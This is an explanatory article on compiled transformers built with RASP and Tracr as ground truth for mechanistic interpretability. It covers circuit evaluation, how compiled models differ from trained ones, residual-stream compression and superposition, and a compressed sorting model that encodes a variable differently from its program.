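# Making constructed transformers more realistic: compression, circuit training and learned programs

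## Compiled transformers and how they differ from trained ones

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It passes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words or other symbols) through a stack of layers and returns a prediction. Its weights, the numbers that govern this arithmetic, come from training, in which an optimisation procedure adjusts them over many examples until the outputs are good. Nobody writes down how the finished network reaches its answers. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to work this out from the weights and the activations, which are the intermediate numbers the network computes on a given input.

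The work is hard to check because a trained network comes with no ground truth about how it functions. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, still call the lack of a reliable ground truth a bottleneck for the field. A circuit is the set of internal parts and connections that produces a given behaviour. Since the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a proposed one by proxies. The most common proxy is faithfulness, which measures how well the proposed circuit reproduces the whole network's behaviour when everything outside it is disabled. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) ran automatic circuit-finding methods on small networks from a benchmark that supplies a reference circuit for every task, and compared pairs of equal-sized candidates from the same method. The worse candidate scored higher on faithfulness in 13% to 24% of the pairs, depending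 on the method.

Circuits that people find by hand are not obviously a safer ground truth. One of the most studied is a circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, for working out which of two people named in a sentence receives something. Several evaluations treated this circuit as the correct answer. In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) measured how often tampering with each part of the model changed its output, and found that some parts outside the circuit mattered more than some parts inside it. Tampering with one component that the circuit leaves unlabelled changed the output 99.9% of the time.

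Some researchers have therefore built transformers whose mechanism they know in advance, which gives them a ground truth for checking explanations. The most direct way is to write a short program and calculate, without any training, a set of weights that carries it out. The result, called a compiled transformer, has a mechanism that is known for certain. But it looks very little like a trained network, and a method for explaining networks may succeed on it because of those differences.

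### What the parts of a transformer do

At every token position, a transformer keeps a vector (a list of numbers) that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as an encoding of the token and its position. Each layer reads from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix, computes a result, and writes by adding that result back in. At any depth, the stream is the sum of the initial encoding and everything the layers have added so far, so information persists unless a later layer subtracts it.

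Two sorts of layer alternate. An attention layer contains one or more heads, and heads are the only parts that move information between positions. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions of the sequence, which add up to one, and writes a weighted average of what it reads there. If $x$ is the matrix of residual vectors, one per row, then a head computes

$$A = \mathrm{softmax}(x W_{QK} x^{T}), \qquad \text{output} = A\,x\,W_{OV}.$$

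The softmax function turns arbitrary scores into positive weights that sum to one. $W_{QK}$ determines which positions the head attends to, and $W_{OV}$ determines what it copies from them and in which direction it writes. The other type of layer, the multi-layer perceptron (MLP), processes each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, sets negative results to zero, and multiplies by a second matrix.

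### Programs for transformers, and a compiler

*Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language designed around these parts. Its basic object is the sequence operation, a function that takes the input and returns a sequence of the same length. Of the two built-in operations, `tokens` returns the input and `indices` returns the positions 0, 1, 2 and so on. Elementwise operations, which correspond to MLPs, transform each entry on its own, so `indices+1` applied to "hi" gives [1, 2].

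To combine information from different positions, a programmer needs `select` and `aggregate`, which together correspond to an attention head. `select` takes two sequences and a condition, and returns a square table of true and false values that marks, for each position, which positions satisfy the condition. `aggregate` takes this table and a sequence of values, and averages the selected values for each position. If the first position selects only itself, the second selects the first two and the third selects all three, then aggregating [10, 20, 30] gives [10, 15, 20]. Reversing a word takes one `select`, in which each position selects the position equally far from the other end, and one `aggregate` over the tokens. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because a transformer has a fixed number of layers.

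Weiss and colleagues could work out how many layers and heads a program needs, but they did not produce weights. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) introduced a compiler from Google DeepMind that turns a program into weights. Tracr restricts the language slightly. It forbids combining two selectors with "and" or "or", and it requires a beginning-of-sequence token (bos) at the start of every input. The programmer must also choose how the model stores each variable. A categorical variable gets one dimension per possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest (a one-hot code). A numerical variable gets a single dimension, which holds its value.

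The first four of Tracr's six compilation steps turn a program into blocks arranged in layers. First, Tracr traces the program into a graph of operations. Second, it works out every value that each variable could take, which is possible because the vocabulary and the maximum length are finite. Third, it translates each operation separately, using a library of hand-designed blocks. An elementwise operation on categorical variables becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, and a select-aggregate pair becomes an attention head. Fourth, it assigns the blocks to layers so that each block comes after the ones it depends on.

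The fifth step matters most for what follows. Tracr gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, orthogonal to all the others, and reserves that subspace in every layer. Even a variable that one layer writes and the next layer uses occupies its dimensions throughout the network, so the width of the stream is the sum of the widths of all the program's variables. The sixth step writes out the weight matrices.

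Softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero, so Tracr approximates exact selection with widely spaced attention scores. It builds a matrix that scores selected tokens 1 and unselected tokens 0, and usually scores bos ½. It then multiplies all the scores by 100. After the softmax, a selected token outweighs bos by a factor of $e^{50}$, and bos outweighs an unselected token by the same factor. The selected tokens therefore share practically all the attention equally. If the program selects no tokens, bos receives practically all the attention, and the head returns a default value.

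### A compiled counter, step by step

The running example of the Tracr paper, and of several later ones, is a program named frac_prevs. At each position it computes the fraction of tokens so far, the current one included, that equal "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiled model has a residual stream of 14 dimensions. Twelve hold the input: one-hot codes for the token and position, plus a constant 1 that the layers use. The other two hold the numerical variables `is_x` and `frac_prevs` and are empty at the start.

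For the input bos, x, a, c, x, the first attention layer does nothing and is present only because the architecture must begin with one. The first MLP reads the token code and writes a 1 into the `is_x` dimension at the two positions that hold an x. The second attention layer has a single head, which compares position codes to attend equally to the current token and all earlier ones, and averages their `is_x` values. At the a, for instance, it averages a 1 and a 0. The last MLP does nothing, and the `frac_prevs` dimension holds the model's output.

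| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tokens over which the head averages | x | x, a | x, a, c | x, a, c, x |
| `frac_prevs`, the output | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Anyone can follow this computation by printing the residual stream, since every dimension has a label. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) attributes the readability of such weights to the compilation pipeline rather than a training objective.

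### Circuits and interventions

This model's circuit consists of the first MLP, the head in the second attention layer, and the connections linking them to the input, each other and the output. The idle layers are not part of it. When there is no program to consult, researchers identify the parts of a circuit by intervening on the network while it runs.

An ablation removes a component's contribution by replacing its output with something uninformative. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a dataset, and resample ablation uses its output on another input. If the network's answers stay the same, the component was probably not needed.

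An interchange intervention makes the same replacement as a resample ablation but tests a more specific prediction. The experimenter runs the model on a base input, sets some internal variable to the value it would have on a source input, and checks whether the output changes exactly as the proposed mechanism predicts. Suppose the base is `bos, x, a, c, x`, the source is `bos, a, x, c, a`, and the experimenter replaces the output of the first MLP. The `is_x` values become 0, 1, 0, 0. If the program describes the model correctly, the answer must change from 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2 to 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, and the same swap on an idle layer must leave the answer unchanged.

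Even with a compiled model, the choice of ablation affects which connections count as the circuit. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) tested an automatic method named ACDC on two compiled models, one that reverses a list and one that computes the proportion of x's. ACDC works backwards from the output and discards every connection whose removal makes little difference. With zero ablation, it recovered both circuits perfectly, 15 connections in the first and 10 in the second. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) tested three circuit-finding methods on the same two models, using one answer key for the connections that matter under zero ablation and another for those that matter under resampling. All three methods scored perfectly when the key and the method used the same ablation, but less than perfectly when the ablations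 differed.

frac_prevs is an example of how this can happen. Its position codes are the same for any two inputs of equal length, so swapping them between such inputs has no effect, but setting them to zero destroys the attention pattern. The program specifies how the model computes its answer, but whether the position codes count as part of the circuit is a matter of convention, and anyone who reports a score against ground truth has to say which convention they used.

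### Where compiled models depart from trained ones

Most of the weights and activations in a Tracr model are exactly zero. Gupta and colleagues trained an ordinary transformer on the frac_prevs task and compared the distribution of weights in one MLP matrix across the two models. The KL divergence between the distributions, which is 0 when they are identical, was 6.87. It was 0.16 between the same ordinary transformer and a network trained to follow the compiled circuit with a method called SIIT. In *TracrBench*, a collection of 121 compiled models, Thurnherr and Scheurer (2024) add that the matrices have unnatural ranks. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions it reads or writes.

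A second peculiarity is that the features of a compiled model line up with the axes of the residual stream, so each coordinate has one meaning. A third is that the model has no superposition, because Tracr's fifth step rules it out. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, use the term for storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. They trained a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90% of the time, the network kept all five and arranged their directions as a regular pentagon. Neighbouring directions are then 72 degrees apart, so a feature with value 1 also registers as about 0.31 on each of its neighbours. This interference does little harm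 because two rare features seldom occur together. Researchers suspect that large language models also use superposition, on a much larger scale, which would be one reason why their individual neurons are so hard to interpret.

Tracr also omits layer normalisation, which most trained transformers use to rescale the residual vector to a standard size before a layer processes it. A numerical variable such as `frac_prevs` is stored as the size of one entry in that vector, so a rescaling that depends on all the other entries would distort it.

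Because of the factor of 100, a compiled attention head either ignores a token or gives it the same share of attention as every other selected token, whereas trained heads can weight tokens by degrees. Lindner and colleagues note that circuits in real language models often work by making some next tokens slightly more likely and others slightly less, and RASP cannot express this kind of computation.

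Finally, each compiled model performs one small task. The largest in TracrBench has 2.7 million parameters, but a typical program there calls only about six RASP functions. A language model performs a vast number of subtasks with the same weights, in a residual stream that can be tens of thousands of dimensions wide.

The program may also be unrealistic, in that training would have found a different one. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers on tasks for which they had RASP solutions. On list reversal, the trained network's second layer matched the program's mirror-image selector, but its first layer did not match. The program's first layer spreads its attention evenly to compute the length, while the trained one attended more to the last position. Their sorting program needs two layers, but a trained one-layer network reached 99% accuracy, apparently by counting how often each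 symbol of the small alphabet occurred.

Despite these differences, Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that compiled models are suitable for testing interpretability methods, though not for developing them. They reason that a method that works on trained networks should also work on these simpler ones, so failure is informative even if success is not. Lindner and colleagues likewise describe a minimum bar, but caution that some methods might rely on properties that real models have and compiled ones lack. For example, a tool built to separate superposed features has nothing to separate in frac_prevs, so a poor result there would be weak evidence against it. The minimum bar is therefore fair only for methods that do not depend on the missing properties. There is also evidence that the bar is low. When Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on compiled models and on SIIT-trained networks with the same circuits,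 it identified the right components at least as well in the compiled models on almost every task.

One of the gaps is cheap to close. Nothing in the mathematics of the residual stream singles out its axes, as Elhage, Nanda and their co-authors pointed out in 2021, so one can rotate the whole space without changing what the model does. Let $R$ be a rotation matrix. Replace every residual vector $x$ by $xR$, every matrix $W$ that reads from the stream by $R^{T}W$, and every matrix that writes to it by $WR$. Each layer then computes $xRR^{T}W = xW$, exactly as before, but the value of `is_x` now lies smeared over all 14 coordinates and no longer shows up in a printout. Lindner and colleagues suggest this for anyone who wants to disguise a compiled model. (A random rotation may even overdo it. According to Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, the axes of trained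 transformers do carry some special significance in practice, and the provisional culprit is Adam, a widely used training algorithm.)

The rotation also fills many of the zeros in the matrices that read from or write to the residual stream, but the improvement is superficial. An unused layer's matrices are all zeros and stay that way under any rotation. The first MLP of frac_prevs still writes to a single direction, so its output matrix still has rank one. The rotation preserves the angles between features, so orthogonal variables remain orthogonal and there is still no superposition. Attention scores are also unchanged, so they are just as close to binary. Lowering the factor of 100 would soften the attention, but unselected tokens would then contribute to the averages and the fractions would be wrong.

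Superposition is harder to add because it introduces errors. When the directions for two variables overlap, every layer that reads one variable also picks up a little of the other, and the model keeps working only if the directions suit the task. Lindner and colleagues therefore learn the directions by training a projection of the residual stream into fewer dimensions, with all other weights fixed. Gupta and colleagues object that this leaves the model's structure unchanged, and that components that were entirely zero remain so. Giving those components realistic weights requires training the layers themselves, which could then stop following the program.

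## Compressing a compiled counting model into fewer dimensions

Rotating the residual stream doesn't change what any layer reads, because $RR^T$ is the identity matrix. Lindner and colleagues replace the square matrix $R$ with a $D \times d$ matrix $W$, where $D$ is the width of the compiled model's residual stream and $d$ is smaller. The product $WW^T$ has rank at most $d$, so it cannot be the identity, and some of what the layers write may be altered or lost. They train $W$ to minimize the harm this does.

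They compressed the model partly to make it more realistic, since trained models use their residual stream far more efficiently than Tracr does. They also wanted to study superposition, which earlier work had examined mostly in networks of one or two layers running very simple algorithms. A compressed Tracr model runs an algorithm of several steps, and all the features compressed into it are named.

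### One matrix and two losses

The compressed model keeps all the layers of the compiled one and changes only their access to the stream, which now holds $d$ numbers per position. To read, a layer multiplies the stream by $W^T$, which expands it to $D$ numbers again. It then computes its result exactly as before and multiplies that result by $W$ to write it. If $z_i$ is the compressed stream after layer $i$, with one row per position, and $g_i$ is the function that layer $i$ computes in the compiled model, then

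$$z_0 = x_0 W, \qquad z_i = z_{i-1} + g_i(z_{i-1}W^T)\,W,$$

where $x_0$ is the original encoding of the tokens and positions. Every layer shares the same $W$, and all the other weights stay frozen. For frac_prevs, with its 14 dimensions, a compression to six therefore leaves 14 × 6 = 84 numbers to train.

Training minimises the average, over input sequences $s$, of the sum of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{out}} = \text{loss}\big(y(s), \hat{y}_W(s)\big), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{layer}} = \sum_i \big(h_i(s) - \hat{h}_{W,i}(s)\big)^2.$$

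The output loss compares the compiled model's final answer, $y$, with the compressed model's, $\hat{y}_W$. It is the mean squared error for a numerical answer, such as a fraction, and the cross-entropy for a categorical answer, which penalizes giving low probability to the right category. The layer loss compares the two models' output vectors at each layer. Without it, training could produce any $W$ that gave the right answers, even if the compressed model computed them differently from the compiled one. Lindner and colleagues weighted the two losses equally and report that other weightings gave similar results.

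The optimiser was AdamW, a version of Adam that also shrinks every trained weight a little at each step (weight decay, here with a factor of 0.1). Training ran for 300,000 steps on batches of 256 inputs, and the learning rate fell linearly from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ over the first half. Each run took one to four hours on two CPU cores, depending on model size. The problem is very small by machine learning standards. The compiled frac_prevs model has a vocabulary of four letters and accepts up to four of them after bos, so there are only 256 different full-length inputs.

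### What a layer reads

Let $x$ be the sum, in the original $D$ coordinates, of the initial encoding and everything the layers have written so far. All of it went through the same $W$, so the compressed stream is $xW$, and a layer that reads the stream gets

$$xWW^T.$$

Row $j$ of $W$, written $w_j$, is the direction in the small space that stores feature $j$ of the large one. The entry of $WW^T$ in row $i$ and column $j$ is the dot product $w_i \cdot w_j$. The value that a layer reads for feature $j$ is therefore

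$$|w_j|^2\,x_j + \sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_i.$$

The diagonal entry $|w_j|^2$ is the share of the feature that survives, and it falls to 0 if the compression drops the feature altogether. The off-diagonal entries are interference from the other features. (The heat maps in the Tracr paper label this matrix $W^TW$, which is correct for column vectors and a $W$ of size $d$ by $D$, the convention of *Toy Models of Superposition*. With row vectors and a $W$ of size $D$ by $d$ it has to be $WW^T$.)

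The smallest interesting case has three features in two dimensions. Place their directions at 120 degrees to one another, each with length 1:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -\tfrac12 & \tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2} \end{pmatrix}, \qquad WW^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & 1 & -\tfrac12 \\ -\tfrac12 & -\tfrac12 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The cosine of 120 degrees is −1/2, so each active feature subtracts half its value from the reading of every other feature.

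| Features in the stream | What a layer reads | After setting negatives to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

When only one feature is active, the errors are all negative, and the step in an MLP that replaces negative numbers with zero can remove them. Elhage and colleagues make the same point about their toy networks, where this negative interference does no harm. When two features are active, each reads at half strength. When all three are active, their directions add up to zero and the features vanish. The triangle therefore works well only for features that exclude one another.

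Attention heads tolerate less interference than MLPs. Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the softmax output, but a compiled head multiplies its scores by 100, which magnifies any differences between them. If interference makes the raw scores of two selected tokens differ by 0.01, they differ by 1 after the multiplication, and one token gets about 2.7 times as much attention as the other. The head in frac_prevs must attend equally to all selected positions, which requires $W$ to arrange the position codes so that the interference is nearly the same for each of them.

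The stream stays compressed between layers, so a variable that the first layer writes and the tenth layer reads goes through $WW^T$ only once. Depth alone therefore does not compound the distortion. Errors can still accumulate, because each layer computes from distorted inputs and adds the result to the stream.

### An ordinary transformer of width d

The extra multiplications by $W$ and $W^T$ look like an addition to the architecture, but they can be absorbed into the weights. In an attention head, the compressed model computes its scores as $(zW^T)W_{QK}(zW^T)^T$, which equals $z(W^TW_{QK}W)z^T$. The same regrouping works for everything else that reads or writes:

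$$W_{QK}' = W^T W_{QK} W, \qquad W_{OV}' = W^T W_{OV} W, \qquad W_1' = W^T W_1, \qquad W_2' = W_2 W.$$

$W_1$ and $W_2$ are the first and second matrices of an MLP. The table that encodes tokens and positions is multiplied on the right by $W$, and the final read-out is multiplied on the left by $W^T$. The result is a standard transformer whose residual stream has $d$ unlabeled coordinates. Anyone who keeps $W$ can still look up the direction of each named feature, because those directions are the rows of $W$. Lindner and colleagues suggest testing methods that try to undo superposition by giving them a compressed model and checking whether they recover the original features.

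### From fourteen dimensions to six

The compiled frac_prevs model can be compressed from 14 dimensions to about $d = 6$ with essentially no loss of accuracy in the fractions it computes. Below that, the error starts to rise.

Lindner and colleagues inspected the matrix $WW^T$ for a model compressed to eight dimensions to see how it represented the features. The codes for the letters a, b and c are gone. The program's output depends only on which tokens are x, so giving the letter a a direction would only add interference, and weight decay pulls the unused rows of $W$ towards zero. The three features used in the computation, the token code for x, `is_x` and `frac_prevs`, mostly have directions of their own. The position codes overlap with one another. Only one is active at any position, as with the features in the first row of the table above. Elhage and colleagues had found the same pattern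 in their toy networks, where features that never occurred together tended to overlap.

In the paper's compressed model, the direction for `is_x` partly coincides with the direction for the token code of x. The two carry almost the same information, except that `is_x` is empty until the first MLP has run. In the toy networks, too, features that occur together end up close to each other when there is no room to keep them at right angles, and under more pressure they merge into one. But those features were independent inputs, whereas in frac_prevs the model computes `is_x` from the token code, a case the toy networks had not covered.

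That overlap affects whether the program is still the ground truth for the compressed model. Suppose that $|w_j|^2$ for `is_x` is 0.7 and that its dot product with the token code for x is 0.3. At a position that holds an x, both features equal 1 by the time the attention head reads them, so the head reads 0.7 + 0.3 = 1. That value is correct, as is the final fraction, and each layer's own output matches the compiled model. But 30% of the signal goes directly from the token code to the head, bypassing the first MLP, and the program contains no such shortcut. An interchange intervention on that MLP would therefore move the answer only 70% of the way to the value that the program predicts. The size of the effect in the real compressed model depends on the actual overlap, and running the intervention would measure it.

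### Why principal component analysis keeps the wrong things

Principal component analysis (PCA), a much older way to reduce the dimension of vectors, finds the directions along which the data vary most and keeps the first $d$. No other linear projection onto $d$ dimensions reproduces the original vectors with a smaller average squared error. PCA also does not need the 300,000 training steps used for the learned projection. Lindner and colleagues applied it to the same model at $d = 8$, but unlike the learned projection, it did not separate the features the task needs from those it does not.

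This happens because PCA ranks directions by variance, which has little to do with usefulness. Suppose the inputs are random and the four letters are equally likely. Across the letter positions, the code for a is 1 a quarter of the time, so its variance is ¼ × ¾, or about 0.19. The variable `frac_prevs` is an average over one to four letters, which lowers its variance to about 0.10. PCA therefore favors the useless letter code over the model's answer, which has about half the variance. The compiled layers also rely on the constant 1, but it never varies, so PCA gives it no weight unless one stores the mean separately.

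The learned projection is linear, like PCA, but its loss depends on what the layers and the read-out do with the stream, not on how well the stream can be reconstructed. Gupta and colleagues call the compression a linear autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then restores it. The name fits the method's structure, which projects down through $W$ and back up through $W^T$, but not its training. Elhage and colleagues note that a linear model trained to restore its input essentially performs PCA, and that it never benefits from representing more features than it has dimensions. Lindner and colleagues can get a different result because their $W$ sits inside a network with nonlinear layers, which affect the loss.

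### How much of the saving is superposition

The Tracr paper describes these results as superposition induced in a compiled model. But part of the saving is possible simply because Tracr's fourteen dimensions were never independent. Exactly one position code and one token code are active at every position, so the constant 1 always equals the sum of the position codes and also the sum of the token codes. The bos token always sits at position 0, so those two codes are identical. One more dimension is reserved for padding and stays empty if no input needs it. Without padding, the vectors in the stream span only ten dimensions, and projecting onto those ten would change nothing that any layer reads. Dropping the codes for a, b and c reduces the number to eight, still without any error in the remaining features.

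The heat map at $d = 8$ would show overlapping position codes even if the projection were error-free, because such a projection removes the redundancy between them and the constant. Overlap between named features is therefore not enough to prove that the model tolerates interference. The result at $d = 6$ is better evidence, because six dimensions are too few to keep all the remaining features exact. The model must merge some of them, drop some more, or tolerate harmless errors.

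A later experiment suggests that redundancy accounts for most of what compression removes from compiled models in general. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, compressed Tracr models for reversing and for sorting a sequence. They followed the scheme of Lindner and colleagues with one change: they set negative values to zero after expanding the stream, so that small interference could cancel as it does in the toy networks. To measure superposition without relying on the program's labels, they used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to describe each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. They computed the share $p_i$ of the total activation that goes to each direction, and from these shares an effective number of features,

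$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If ten directions share the activation equally, $F$ is 10, and if one of them dominates, $F$ is close to 1. The ratio of $F$ to the number of dimensions measures superposition. By this definition, superposition begins when the ratio exceeds 1.

The compiled reversal model has 45 dimensions and started with a ratio of effective features to dimensions of about 0.3, so most of its stream was redundant. As the compression tightened, the ratio rose towards 1 and stopped there. The number of effective features then fell with the number of dimensions, and performance eventually collapsed. Sorting followed the same pattern. Bereska and colleagues also trained transformers of the same shape from scratch, and these had the same number of effective features as the compiled models, about 12 for reversal and 10 for sorting, so the limit appears to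 come from the task rather than from Tracr. Their explanation is that superposition depends on features being rarely active, whereas a model needs much the same features every time it reverses a sequence.

They call these findings exploratory, and frac_prevs was not among their tasks, so the two papers do not strictly contradict each other. Still, anyone who compresses a compiled model should expect little of the kind of superposition that researchers suspect in language models. When a program has a dozen features and nearly all are in use, there is no reason to pack them more tightly than one per dimension. The matching counts do modestly support compression as a way to make compiled models more realistic, since by this one measure a Tracr model compressed to its limit resembles a trained model more than the uncompressed original does.

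### More freedom, less control

Lindner and colleagues deliberately imposed a strict constraint by using a single shared matrix. They name three ways to loosen it: using a different projection at each layer, using separate matrices for reading and writing, or training some of the weights they had kept frozen. Each would make the compressed model more flexible and perhaps more realistic, but would weaken the guarantee that it still runs the original program.

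When the same matrix $W$ is used for writing and reading, $WW^T$ is symmetric, so if feature A leaks into the reading of feature B, then B leaks into A by the same amount. The diagonal entries are squared lengths and cannot be negative. Separate matrices would replace $WW^T$ with $W_{\text{write}}W_{\text{read}}^T$, which has neither restriction. Training could then protect one variable from interference at the expense of another, or even flip a variable's sign between writing and reading. If each layer had its own projection, what a layer reads would also depend on which earlier layer had written it. A variable would no longer have one fixed direction across the model, and a table of labels would need an entry for every pair of layers.

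Training the frozen weights is the largest step of the three. While they stay fixed, every head and MLP can only do what the compiler designed it to do, though on somewhat distorted inputs. Once they are trained too, only the loss keeps the model close to the program. Even the strict version doesn't guarantee a match, since a compiled sorting model compressed with one shared matrix encoded one of its variables differently from the program.

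### What a linear projection cannot change

Gupta and colleagues make the opposite complaint, that the method changes too little, because the structure stays the same and all-zero components stay zero. If $W_{OV}$ is a matrix of zeros, the absorbed weight $W^TW_{OV}W$ is also zero for any $W$, so the idle layers of frac_prevs stay idle after any amount of compression.

Compression has the other limits of a rotation too. It does not raise the ranks of the matrices, and attention stays close to binary, apart from whatever interference adds. The compressed model has the same number of layers, heads per layer and hidden units per MLP as the compiled model.

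Compression makes the test harder for tools that look for features in the residual stream. It removes the two most obvious giveaways, because the features are no longer aligned with the axes and no longer all orthogonal. For tools that look for circuits, the test is almost as easy as before. These tools have to decide which heads and MLPs contribute to the answer, and in a compressed model they can rule out the idle ones because those write exactly zero on every input. In a trained network, the components outside a circuit also write nonzero outputs, and it is difficult to establish that those outputs are irrelevant to the answer.

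Researchers who need compiled algorithms in less artificial networks have therefore turned to retraining. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, wanted a large set of models known to share an algorithm. They wrote six different RASP programs to decide whether a list of ten numbers is a permutation of 1 to 10, and needed 100 networks for each program, with varied weights and architectures. Projecting the residual stream can vary only its width and directions. They instead used the training method of Gupta and colleagues, and all 600 networks reached at least 96% accuracy.

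## Compressed models that solve the task in an unexpected way

A small network can produce good outputs through a mechanism its builders did not intend. Lindner and colleagues applied their projection to a second compiled program, sort_unique, which sorts a list of numbers without duplicates. The compressed model still sorted correctly, but it stored one variable differently. A related problem arose with a network that researchers at Apollo Research had trained, without a compiler, to test a new interpretability method. The network appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons, but later work traced its good score to something else.

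### Sorting three numbers

The program fits in two lines:

```
target_pos = selector_width(select(tokens, tokens, <))
output = aggregate(select(target_pos, indices, ==), tokens)
```

The first line counts, for each token, how many other tokens are smaller. Positions start at 0, so this count is also the token's place in the sorted list. The second line fetches, for each position, the token that belongs there. (The Tracr paper prints `<=` instead of `<`, which would count the token itself and make every position one too high, but the accompanying text describes the strict comparison.)

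Tracr turns the counting operation, `selector_width`, into an attention head followed by an MLP. The head attends equally to bos and to all the smaller tokens, and writes down the share of attention that went to bos. If there are $w$ smaller tokens, that share is $1/(1+w)$, and the MLP recovers $w$ by inverting it and subtracting 1. For the input 3, 1, 2:

| Token | 3 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller tokens | 1 and 2 | none | 1 |
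| Attention to bos | 1/3 | 1 | 1/2 |
| `target_pos` | 2 | 0 | 1 |

A second attention head then moves the tokens. Output position 0 attends to the token whose `target_pos` is 0, position 1 to the token whose `target_pos` is 1, and so on, so the output is 1, 2, 3. Tracr encodes `target_pos` as a one-hot vector because its attention heads can only compare categorical variables.

### The same answers with a different encoding

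The compressed model sorts with nearly perfect accuracy. To find out whether it also still follows the program, Lindner and colleagues compared its output at each layer with that of the compiled model. They used cosine similarity,

$$\cos(u, v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{|u|\,|v|},$$

which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The average stayed around 0.8, even though the layer loss had penalised differences of this kind throughout training.

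They inspected the individual outputs and attributed the gap to `target_pos`. The compiled model uses one dimension for each possible position, but the compressed model appears to use only one in total, which suggests that it stores the target position as a number.

In the example, the token 2 has target position 1, whose one-hot code is (0, 1, 0). If the compressed model stores the position as a number in the first of these three dimensions, its code is (1, 0, 0). Both codes identify the same position, but their cosine is 0. Suppose both vectors also have three more entries, for the token code, the position code and the constant, each equal to 1. The vectors then share three of their four nonzero entries, and the cosine rises to 3/4. These numbers are only an illustration, but they show how a score near 0.8 is possible even when the two models encode one variable completely differently.

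A model with frozen layers can change an encoding through the trained projection $W$. The first MLP still produces a one-hot vector, but $W$ then maps each possible position to its own vector in the smaller space. If training places all these vectors along one line, at different distances from the origin, the residual stream encodes the position as a single number. This encoding may arise because it uses fewer dimensions.

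It is less clear how the second head finds the right token. It computes its scores from products, and a product of two numbers is not largest when the numbers match. For output position 1, the target positions 0, 1 and 2 would score 0, 1 and 2, so the head would pick the wrong token. Either the head also uses some other signal in the residual stream, or the encoding is not purely numerical.

The program still correctly describes the compressed model's outputs, and it may also correctly describe the order of the steps, counting first and moving second, but it is wrong about the encoding. If the compressed model is used as a test case, a tool that correctly reported a single direction for `target_pos` would be scored as wrong against an answer key taken from the compiler.

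### What cosine similarity cannot settle

Two models can compute the same thing in the same way and still have a low cosine similarity. Rotating the residual stream of a compiled model leaves its computation unchanged, but the cosine between its raw coordinates before and after a random rotation would be near zero. The measure is meaningful only when both models' outputs are in the same coordinates. Even then, a low value could mean either that the compressed model encodes the same information differently or that it has lost information.

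A high cosine similarity also doesn't prove that the two models use the same mechanism. In the earlier example of a compressed frac_prevs model, the cosine similarity would be 1 because every layer's own output matched the compiled model's, yet 30% of the signal bypassed the first MLP. Cosine similarity ignores length too, so it would stay at 1 if every output shrank by half.

An interchange intervention could test the order of the steps even if the experimenter doesn't know whether the first MLP encodes target positions as one-hot codes or as numbers. The experimenter would run the compressed model on 3, 1, 2, but replace the first MLP's output with its output on 1, 2, 3. Those tokens are already sorted, so their target positions are 0, 1 and 2. If the second head moves tokens according to the first MLP's output, the model should return 3, 1, 2 unchanged.

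Lindner and colleagues see the result as a setback for adding compression to the compiler, because the compiler's labels are no longer an exact ground truth, even under a fairly restrictive projection. They also see it as an opportunity to study the surprising ways in which networks often solve algorithmic tasks. Working out such a solution usually means reverse-engineering the whole model, but here comparing the model with a known program narrows the search to one variable.

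The second reading needs a qualification, because Lindner and colleagues trained only the projection, under pressure to save dimensions, and a compiler had designed the layers. The result is evidence about which encodings survive in a narrow residual stream, and a network that learned to sort from scratch might learn different ones.

### Storing features and computing with them

Compression leaves a Tracr model's MLPs as wide as before, so any superposition it creates is in how the model stores its variables. This does not show whether a network can also compute in superposition.

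Features stored in superposition are useful only if a later step can recover each one accurately enough. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) emphasise in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that this depends on the type of readout. Two features can share a single dimension if one raises its value and the other lowers it. When both features are rare, a readout that sets negative numbers to zero recovers each almost perfectly, whereas the best linear readout accounts for only half of the variance in each.

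Computing in superposition means producing more nonlinear functions of the inputs than there are neurons. Elhage and colleagues introduced the idea with the absolute value, which is easy to build from neurons that set negative inputs to zero, an operation called ReLU:

$$|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

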